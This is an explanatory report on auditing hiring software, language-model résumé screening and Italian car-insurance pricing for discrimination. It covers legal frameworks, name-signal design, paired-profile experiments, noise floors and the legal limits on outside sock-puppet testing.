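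In the same data, rejections tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the models had decided independently. To find out whether these applicants had chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people whose runs succeeded received at least 52 recommendations. These queries gave results for applications that nobody had sent, which the outcome data lacked.

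About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimate the total adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few people reported their race. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

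The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and could not tell whether another model would have worked as well for the employer with a smaller gap. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, refers to "the real discrimination happening job by job", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish that an employer broke the law.

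### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court accepted the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs*, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

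An attribute flip that changes the classifier's output is mainly evidence of disparate treatment. Disparate treatment requires intent, but the employer doesn't have to be hostile. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled against a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead, even though the company's stated aim was to protect unborn children. It is less clear how a court would treat an employer that didn't know its model had learned to use applicants' sex.

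A gap in real outcomes is evidence of disparate impact, but a worker needs more than that to win a case. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional test, in which the worker first has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. QII on group disparity could help with the first step, because it identifies the input that produces the gap.

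European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar definitions for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and an employer can justify it only under narrow exceptions.

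Flips and outcome gaps don't match these legal categories exactly. An employer that chooses a postcode rule to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though flipping race would not change the outcome. Some proxies are also so closely tied to an attribute that courts treat them as the attribute itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. The same court did not treat birthplace this way in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where it found no ethnic discrimination, direct or indirect, when a Danish lender asked a customer born outside the EU for extra identification.

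### US federal enforcement in late 2026

The US government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional. These guidelines include the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

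The Office considers a practice unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger reports that the Office would let employers defend any practice with a plausible connection to the job. It would also require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and to identify an equally effective alternative. Under this reading, a ratio below 0.8 would be much weaker evidence than before.

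The EEOC has since begun to dismantle its rules. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Employers have filed these reports since 1966. The reports cover workers, not applicants, so they could not have revealed the gaps in the pymetrics data, but they are one of the few official sources on who works where. In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

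Title VII has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal law, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that claims under state law also survive. But a worker who sues without the EEOC's help has to get the employer's data through the court, and usually needs some evidence of a gap before the case gets that far.

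## Probing classifiers that read names and free text

Testers can use invented résumés to gather early evidence about a hiring system without the employer's records. But a résumé rarely has a field for race or gender that they can change. So they have to signal the attribute in the text, and most signals also give the classifier other information.

| Signal | What else it can carry | Precaution |
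|---|---|---|
| First name | Age, social class, how common the name is | Use several names per group, matched for these |
| Surname | Ethnic origin, even when the test is about gender | Keep the surname the same in both copies |
| Pronoun | Little, but few people write a résumé in the third person | Write both copies in the third person |
| Club or award | Interests, leadership, political views | Put a comparable club in the other copy |
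| Explicit statement | A hint that gender or race is the point of the exercise | State the attribute in both copies |

Yashwant and colleagues cite an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Suppose a tester looks for this problem by adding a women's rowing club to one of two identical résumés. Any difference in the scores could come from gender or from rowing. If both résumés mention a rowing club and only one includes the word "women's", rowing can't explain a difference in the scores.

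Stating gender explicitly leaves the least doubt about what changed, so it suits a test of whether a model responds to gender at all. A name is closer to what real applicants send. But if changing the name has no effect, the model may not use gender, or it may not associate that name with a gender.

### Choosing the names

Testers usually start with records that link names to race or sex. For each name, they calculate

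$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{\text{people in the group with that name}}{\text{all people with that name}}$$

and keep names that have a high share and enough holders. If 940 of 1,000 registered voters with a certain first name are Black, the share is 94%. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used 320 US first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Earlier research had derived the list from voter registration and mortgage records. They took common surnames with strong racial associations from the 2010 census and gave men and women of the same race the same surname.

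Records show which groups use a name, but a reader may not associate the name with those groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore asked people in Chicago which group they associated with each name before using the names in their experiment. A tester can also prompt the model, in a separate query, for the group it associates with each name. This is only a rough check, because the model's answer may not match how it treats the name in a résumé.

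Names that pass both checks can still differ in age and familiarity. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small language models sentences with a blank, such as one about someone celebrating a 45th birthday, and asked which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, the name's gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. If a tester's Black names were mostly popular in the 2010s and the white names in the 1980s, an age effect could look like a racial one. The study didn't test hiring decisions, so the effects may be larger or smaller for résumés, but they are a good reason to match names by decade and popularity. Name length seems to matter less, since neither Bhetwal and colleagues nor Nghiem and colleagues found that it made a noticeable difference.

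Even well-matched names have their own associations, for example with a famous athlete. Suppose that, apart from any effect of race, individual names raise or lower a score by amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points. With $m$ names per group, the difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard deviation of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

The standard error in the racial gap from the choice of names is 2.8 points with one name per group, 0.9 with ten and 0.4 with 40. Sending the same two names with ten thousand different résumés doesn't reduce the 2.8-point error, because it only measures the difference between those two names more precisely. A confidence interval for a racial gap should therefore allow for the choice of names, for instance by resampling names as well as base résumés.

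A tester can also compare two names from the same group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the changes are weak evidence that race affects the decisions. Nghiem and colleagues found that in seven of eight comparisons, two names associated with the same race were less likely to produce an extreme difference than two names associated with different races.

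### Résumés written by a language model

A language model can write thousands of résumés cheaply, but if it is asked for one for a woman and another for a man, the two can differ in much more than gender. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan measured this in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026. They had six models write 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations, and randomly assigned a gender in the prompts. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, names the models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

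The women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties. When the researchers removed direct references to gender and trained a program to guess gender from the remaining words, the program was right 81% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). In an earlier experiment described by Stanford University (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations from typical male and female names, and found stereotypes that combined gender with age.

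Résumés like these make poor test pairs. If a classifier scores the woman's résumé lower, it may be responding to her gender or to a text that describes a different kind of worker.

Yashwant and colleagues address this by generating résumés in two phases:

1. A language model writes base résumés with no name, age, photo, nationality, religion or disability status. Some must clearly match the job and the others must clearly not match it.
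2. For each base résumé, a new request supplies the whole text and asks for variants that keep the skills and experience but add a demographic signal.

The test includes unsuitable candidates to catch systems that raise the score of everyone with a certain signal. Such a system might still shortlist every qualified candidate, so a test with only qualified candidates could miss that it also promotes unqualified ones.

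Six base résumés with nine variants each make 60 résumés. Writing them takes seven requests, and translating each résumé and listing the characteristics a reader could infer from it takes another 120. The models sometimes replied with a question about whether the request was part of a legitimate audit, so the program confirms that it is and that the candidates are fictitious.

The second phase depends on a model keeping the qualifications unchanged. When the signal is only a name or a pronoun, ordinary search-and-replace is safer because it can't change anything else.

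Yashwant and colleagues also recommend that when a language model scores the résumés, a model from a different family should write them. A model may favour its own style of writing, and the tester could mistake this for a reaction to the candidates. Their own example didn't test this safeguard, because it ranked the résumés with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares it with the job description.

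### The ManpowerGroup example

Six of the seven authors work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company that has a commercial interest in how such audits turn out. They haven't published their code or data, and they present the results as a worked example rather than as a verdict on any product. The example used five jobs, 100 base candidates and ten treatments, one of them neutral. Nine measures for each treatment gave 90 results, of which 86 passed, four were borderline and none failed.

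The average score shifts were between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, all in the variants' favour. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten. Only ten of 100 candidates can be on a shortlist, so at the 3.2% flip rate, an average of 1.6 candidates drop out and 1.6 others replace them, which changes 16% of the shortlist.

The design makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers describe the method as making one demographic change at a time, but each variant in their example changed between two and four characteristics. The variant with the most movement in the ranking described an older woman with a disability, so it is unclear which of the three characteristics mattered. The researchers also coded the neutral treatment as a young man with a French name who lived near the job, so it was not very neutral.

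A more serious problem is that the system ranked each variant only against other candidates given the same treatment. If it deducted 0.3 from the score of every older woman with a disability, their order would stay the same, and only one of the nine measures, the score shift, would reveal the penalty. The shifts were tiny in this example, so there was no such penalty, but an auditor who reused the method should rank each variant against the unchanged candidates.

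To check that the second phase preserved qualifications, Yashwant and colleagues suggest comparing each variant's score with the base résumé's score. But they use the same comparison to measure bias, so a difference could come from either a demographic effect or an accidental change in the qualifications. A better control would be an extra variant that the model rewords without adding any demographic signal. It would also show how much of the average movement of four to five places comes from rewording alone.

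### A paired test on 6,007 job postings

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* on a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and, after dropping incomplete ones, made four pairs of profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

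Fourteen language models each played a hiring manager. They received the job advertisement and one profile at a time, and answered only "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The profiles were structured data instead of written résumés, so the name was the main thing that could vary.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 2.12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues estimate the gap in the human experiment at 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Of the 13 newer models, nine approved Black-named candidates significantly more often, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for multiple testing.

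The researchers ran a similar test for gender, in which GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, and the other two had no clear gap. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models. The evidence that newer models rarely favour white or male names is fairly strong, since it comes from eight companies' models, but the evidence about older models is much weaker because it comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

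Many changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the net gaps. The model with the largest racial gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Gao and colleagues don't report a control with two names from the same group, so some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than race. Their confidence intervals account for variation in job postings but not in names.

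### Opposite gaps that average to zero

The Bocconi researchers also had the models score the résumés, and found almost no gender gap across all 98 occupations combined. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are.

The experiment could separate two sources of the gap, much as the raw gender gap in Rotterdam splits into two parts. The first is the effect of changing only the stated gender on the same document, as in an ordinary attribute flip. The second is the effect of wording, which remains when the model is told the same gender for résumés written for women and for men. Antipov reports that both contributed, so an applicant could lose points when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model read it.

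In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) preregistered the experiment with a third condition, in which the model isn't told the applicant's gender. This condition helps show whether a gap between men and women comes from one group losing points or the other gaining them.

A 2.7% difference in score can matter near a cutoff. In a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through, though that figure depends on where the researchers put the cutoff. When given the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries that averaged 1.6% less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, calls the differences small and well below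 the real pay gap, but notes that software can apply them to thousands of applications.

In a Mexican study that found a similar pattern, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupational categories. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary school teaching. This agreement makes it less likely that the Bocconi result is specific to the American labour market or to résumés written by a model.

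### Name effects in the tails

A small average can also hide large differences for a few applicants. Nghiem and colleagues looked for such differences in résumé summaries, because some hiring systems have a language model summarise each résumé before anyone judges it. They built 1,073 résumés from a US government database of job tasks, matched them with real job postings and varied the name. Four models, GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open ones, produced 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job.

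On average, the summaries for different groups differed by less than one word in length and hardly at all in how positive they sounded. To study the extremes, the researchers ran every résumé twice with the same name and measured how much the fourth sentence changed, for example in how strongly it presented the applicant as taking initiative. They set a threshold that only 5% of these same-name differences exceeded. When they changed the name, considerably more than 5% of the differences exceeded the threshold in the three open models, but only about 5% did in GPT-4o-mini.

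Their automated measure of initiative may exaggerate some differences. In one example, Llama credited a candidate with the "ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and with "staff management" when it was a Black man's. The measure scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1, although many readers would find them similar.

Next, they had two models rate the applicants' fit from 1 to 10. Each résumé had eight versions with different names, and the flip rate here is the share of the 28 possible pairs in which one version reaches the cutoff and the other doesn't. With a cutoff of 6 and summaries written by Gemma, one of the open models, the average flip rates were:

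| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini as rater | Gemma as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these gaps nearly vanished, but individual scores varied more. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have approved the fourth sentence. Reading the whole summary reduced the flips again, and with GPT-4o-mini as the rater, flips were even rarer than for the original résumés.

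Random variation probably explains part of the increase. Each name's summary came from a separate run, so eight summaries for one name would also differ, and the flip rates in the table don't correct for this. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name had an extreme effect on the wording, the wording also changed by an extreme amount when the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that an employer can run each application twice without changing anything and send the unstable cases to a person. This would catch about three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, without needing information about anyone's race or gender.

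### Why the experiments disagree

The results vary. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who report race and gender gaps separately. If Black women gained and Black men lost, the racial gap for men and women combined could be close to zero or even favour Black candidates.

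Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. In Gao and colleagues' test, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black names for GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. Size may also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only 0.16. Both Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct biases, have shifted results in favour of women and minorities. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods have since matured and brought models closer to neutral. By contrast, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, conclude from 29 models and 177 occupations that such training increases the influence of these characteristics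 on hiring decisions.

The mix of jobs tested can determine whether women score higher or lower than men overall. Suppose women score 2.7% lower in male-dominated jobs, 2.7% higher in female-dominated jobs and the same as men elsewhere. If 40% of a tester's jobs are male-dominated and 10% are female-dominated, women score 0.8% lower on average. With the proportions reversed, they score 0.8% higher. Gao and colleagues selected entry-level jobs by searching for words such as "assistant" and "coordinator" in the title. If women hold most of these jobs, that might explain part of the advantage they found for women.

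Results can also depend on whether a profile signals gender through a name or an explicit statement. In the Bocconi study, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps when a name replaced the explicit statement, but GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency. Two testers could therefore publish contradictory findings about the same model if one used only names and the other used only explicit statements.

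Adding detail to a profile can reduce some gaps without removing others. When the Bocconi researchers supplied detailed information about education and experience, the résumés that the models wrote for women and men became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained.

Asking for a choice instead of a score can make a tiny preference look large. A model that scores a woman 7.01 and a man 7.00 might pick the woman every time if it has to choose between them. *FAIRE* (2025) compared both kinds of output. In one set of scoring tests, Llama 3.3 70B's differences were no larger than 0.08 points. When the same model ranked pairs of résumés, women had an average rank of 1.38 and men 1.62, so the woman came first in 62% of pairs. It was still the most balanced model in the ranking test. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also had models choose between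 two CVs, and the models chose women more often in every occupation. The Bocconi study found opposite gaps, and the forced choice may be one reason for the difference.

When a model chooses between two names, their order also affects its choice. The models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested had between 2.5 and 22 times higher odds of choosing the name listed first than the one listed second, a larger effect than that of any characteristic of the names. Testers can correct for this by submitting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model chooses the woman 90% of the time when she comes first and 20% when she comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses her 55% of the time, but a tester who always put her first would report 90%.

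### From a bare model to a hiring product

All these experiments tested models directly or in a simulated hiring process. A commercial product adds its own instructions, document processing and cutoffs, and any of these can change the result.

The ManpowerGroup example shows how a product could remove a signal. Before the ranking step, a language model reduces each résumé to a short text about role, skills, specialty, expertise, education and domains. None of these categories includes a name, so the name may never reach the ranking model. A tester who submitted full résumés directly to the ranking model might find a name effect that the complete system doesn't have. Shortening the résumés first could also explain why the score shifts in the example were so small.

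Other components can add a gap or make decisions less stable. A product that shows recruiters only a one-sentence assessment could behave like the least stable condition in the summary experiment. The ranking method also matters. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which models retrieved the résumés that best matched a job. Some of the models discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

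The vendor's instructions can affect scores more than the original gender difference. In the Bocconi experiments, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España. That is over seven times the 2.7% difference in male-dominated occupations. Outsiders usually can't see these instructions, and a vendor can change them without changing the model.

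A gap in a bare model is therefore a good reason to test products that use it, but it isn't evidence that any particular product has the same gap. A clean result for the model doesn't show that the products are free of gaps, either. A tester can approximate a product more closely by using the same model version, the vendor's instructions if they are available, realistic documents and the employer's actual cutoff. The most direct evidence comes from submitting the résumés to the product itself, as Privacy International did with recruitment platforms.

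## Testing a remote service from outside

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups often have to test a service without the operator's help, using only what the public can access. They can change an attribute and compare the outputs, but they also have to find out which inputs the system uses, how much its outputs vary and whether the law allows the test.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes five types of audit for online platforms. In a code audit, researchers read the program. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users about their experience. In a scraping audit, they send a site repeated requests and record the answers. In a sock puppet audit, they pose as users with invented identities, and in a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people as testers.

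An attribute test from outside is mainly a sock puppet audit, often using a scraping program to submit the profiles. It gives the tester more control than a crowdsourced audit, because the tester can change an invented driver's birthplace and request another quote, while a volunteer would have to lie to do the same. Volunteers are the better choice if the system looks up records about each person, because an invented person has none. Enwereuzor, the driver who sued an Italian insurer, told AlgorithmWatch that insurers already held his personal information.

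### The procedure

1. Find an entry point. This could be a public quote page, an application form, a customer account or a paid API, which lets a program send requests directly. An entry point that returns a number is better than one that returns only a decision.
2. List every field and its permitted values. Try several different answers, because some questions may appear only after others, such as a year of arrival after a foreign birthplace.
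3. Leave out one field at a time to find out which are required. Give every field that isn't part of the test a plausible fixed value, or always leave it blank.
4. Hold constant what the site can collect without asking. This includes the network address, which reveals an approximate location, as well as the device, browser, language settings, cookies and time spent on the page.
5. Submit all versions of one base profile close together, in random order, and then submit one of them again unchanged to measure the noise floor.
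6. Save the whole results page with the inputs, time and network address. Record errors and missing offers too.
7. Repeat at least part of the test on another date, if possible through a different entry point.

Starting each submission in a fresh browser session keeps earlier submissions from affecting it, but the results then apply only to new visitors. A site might treat returning customers differently.

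Some systems give outside auditors no way to submit profiles. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk facing victims of gender-based violence. The auditors could not get the original data, so they used a public record of homicide victims and worked through a civil society group to reach women affected by the system. These methods can reveal a lot about a system's effects, but they can't replace flipping an attribute and checking whether the output changes.

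### Identical CVs with different scores

A free employer account is useful for testing a recruitment platform because employers can see scores that applicants can't. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, opened such accounts in its own name on two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes posting ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using the group's own past job descriptions. One staff member applied for each role with a plain CV of their real career. They first sent the same CV once to each of the ten listings, then ten times to a single listing.

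Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that identical CVs received different scores. On Talenteria, which scores candidates out of 10, identical legal officer CVs scored between 5.5 and 7.23 and identical technologist CVs between 1.9 and 3.3. On Manatal, eight of ten identical submissions scored 28% and the other two scored differently. The variation was larger for a technologist CV written by ChatGPT, which scored 55% on one submission to Manatal and 78% on another. In Talenteria's video interviews with an AI interviewer, the staff members gave the same scripted answers each time, but the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

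The testers set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. The legal officer's scores fell on both sides of this threshold, so the same person could pass or fail by chance. The filter also applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

Privacy International did not vary any sensitive attribute. It kept each candidate's name, career and background the same, and compared different CVs only by whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The results are therefore not evidence for or against discrimination by sex, race or age on either platform.

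An attribute test of these platforms has to find a gap larger than the differences between scores for identical CVs. Suppose a tester sends Talenteria the legal officer's CV once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the scores are 7.0 and 5.8. That 1.2-point gap could be noise, because scores for identical CVs differed by as much as 1.73 points.

A tester can detect a smaller effect by averaging scores over repeated submissions. If the scores follow a bell curve, ten scores span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a range of 1.73 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. The tester would then need about 20 submissions of each version to detect a half-point effect of the name with 80% probability, and about 125 to detect an effect of 0.2 points. The result would apply only to that CV and those two names.

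These figures can help with planning but can't replace new control pairs. They come from two people's CVs and from free trials. Manatal described its AI features as being in beta, and Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month.

### Car insurance quotes in Italy

Fabris and colleagues varied sensitive attributes on a live service in their audit of Italian car insurance. In July 2020 they entered invented drivers into a popular price comparison website. The drivers varied in gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, yearly mileage and claims history, but all were employed, single and childless. The researchers left out 18-year-olds with a powerful car, a combination Italian law doesn't allow, leaving 2,160 profiles. Each search returned 5 to 12 prices, for a total of 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

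In each block, the researchers fixed everything except gender and birthplace, ran the 12 combinations of those two in random order, usually in one browser session, and then repeated the first search as a control. They also randomized the order of the 180 blocks. Because a control pair spanned the whole block, its two searches were further apart in time than most of the pairs that differed in gender or birthplace. If prices drifted during a session, the controls would tend to exaggerate the noise, which makes the comparison conservative. However, because of a design flaw, only the last 71 blocks had a control.

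*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 searches. It replaced the foreign birthplaces with Morocco and China and added marital status, education and profession. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes in each search. A positive median means the first person in the comparison was usually quoted a higher price.

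| Comparison | Median difference, 2020 | Within €5, 2020 | Median difference, 2024 | Within €5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome or Milan | €7 | 5% | €2 | 71% |
| Born in Naples or Milan | €53 | 6% | €113 | 4% |
| Born in Romania or Milan | €39 | 9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Born in Ghana or Milan | €84 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Born in Laos or Milan | €78 | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
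| Born in Morocco or Milan | Not tested | Not tested | €252 | 0% |
| Born in China or Milan | Not tested | Not tested | €128 | 4% |
| Woman or man | €0 | 39% | €0 | 78% |
| Identical searches | €0 | 89% | €0 | 98% |

The effect of a foreign birthplace is far larger than the noise in both years. Identical searches nearly always gave prices within €5 of each other, whereas a search with a foreign birthplace almost never gave the same price as the one for Milan. The result held up three and a half years later, with different countries and a partly different team, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain the first audit's findings.

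It is harder to say whether the problem has grown. The median surcharge for being born in Naples roughly doubled in the table, but for the single cheapest quote it rose only from €27 to €29. The profiles also differed. The 2024 set dropped the 18-year-olds, and a third of its drivers were widowed, although all were 25 or 32.

The median difference for gender was zero in both years, but in 2020 changing the driver's gender moved the price by more than €5 in 61% of pairs, compared with 11% of pairs of identical profiles. The middle 90% of the gender differences ran from €173 in women's favour to €187 against them. These differences matter even if they cancel out overall, because European law has barred insurers from using gender to set premiums since a court ruling in 2011.

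Many of the largest gaps came from missing offers. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of them, the company with the man's cheapest quote did not appear in the woman's results at all. A tester who recorded only each company's prices would have missed this.

A comparison website passes on prices from insurers, so either the website or the insurers could have caused the price differences. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace, which suggests that the website was not solely responsible. In December 2020 the researchers also tested one insurer's own site with 288 profiles and 24 controls. The median surcharge for a driver born in Ghana or Laos was €213 on that site, compared with €243 for the same product on the comparison site. Gender had little effect on this insurer's prices,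 with 90% of the differences between zero and €14.

The direct test also weakened one defence of the practice. An insurer had told Italy's anti-discrimination office that birthplace was a proxy for the country where a driver learned to drive. But that insurer's form in the direct test had a field for when the driver arrived in Italy. The researchers entered a date before the driver got a licence, and drivers born abroad were still quoted higher prices.

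An Irish audit inspired by the Italian one had a different result. In *Pricing risk* (2024), Byrne collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers' websites, using names to signal gender and ethnicity. He found no gap between men and women and no significant difference between names within the same location, but quotes were higher in areas with more ethnic diversity. Byrne compared average predicted quotes, so he could have missed gender effects that cancel out, like those in Italy.

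### What an outsider can't see

An outside tester knows what they entered in the form but not what data the operator added. An insurer might combine a quote request with data about the neighbourhood or the car, and a recruitment platform might search for a candidate on social media. The comparison remains fair if these additions are the same for both profiles in a pair. But if changing the name makes the system retrieve a different real person's records, the tester has unknowingly changed more than one input.

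Anyone who tests through the application form can't see the employer's settings, which can affect scores. When Privacy International added a requirement for one of six languages to a Manatal listing, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV mentioned no language skills. If a tester applies to real jobs and gets different scores from two employers, the tester can't tell whether the difference comes from the platform or from the employers' settings.

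Missing results are ambiguous too. In the 2020 audit, 18-year-olds saw an average of 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds 9.8. Some comparison websites had earlier blamed missing quotes on technical timeouts. Identical searches differed by one quote in 17% of pairs, far too little for chance to explain the gap of 2.7. But a tester can't tell from the results whether the insurer refused to quote or the website left the offer out.

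How the output is used also matters. An insurance quote is close to a final decision because the customer can usually accept it. A match score from a recruitment platform is only advice if a recruiter reads the CV anyway. Talenteria told Privacy International that employers should not use its scores as the sole basis for rejecting anyone. The test accounts could show that the platform allowed automatic rejection, but not how many employers switch it on.

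Finally, an outsider doesn't know who uses the service. A sixth of the Italian profiles had Laos as their birthplace, but only 69 Lao citizens lived in Italy. The surcharge for being born in Laos is good evidence that an insurer's rule lacks a statistical basis, since no company could have learned it from so few drivers, but it affects almost nobody. The smaller surcharge for Romanians could cost far more in total, because more than 1.1 million Romanian citizens lived in Italy. Rondina and colleagues chose Morocco and China because their citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in the country.

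### Terms of service and US computer-misuse law

Many sites' terms of service forbid fake accounts, so testers in the United States long feared that using one could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The Act punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access.

Sandvig, three other researchers and a media organisation challenged the law in 2016. Two of the researchers, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided that this would not be a crime. It held that a user accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an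 "authentication gate", such as a password that protects someone else's account. A researcher who logs in to a test account with its own password does not bypass such a gate.

The court reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and easy to overlook, so they give too little warning to justify criminal punishment. Treating every breach as a crime would also let website owners decide what counts as a crime. The court dismissed the case on these grounds, without ruling on whether the Constitution protects such research.

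The decision left several risks open:

- Breaking the terms can still lead to a civil lawsuit.
- The court did not decide whether a letter telling a tester to stop would make further visits unauthorised.
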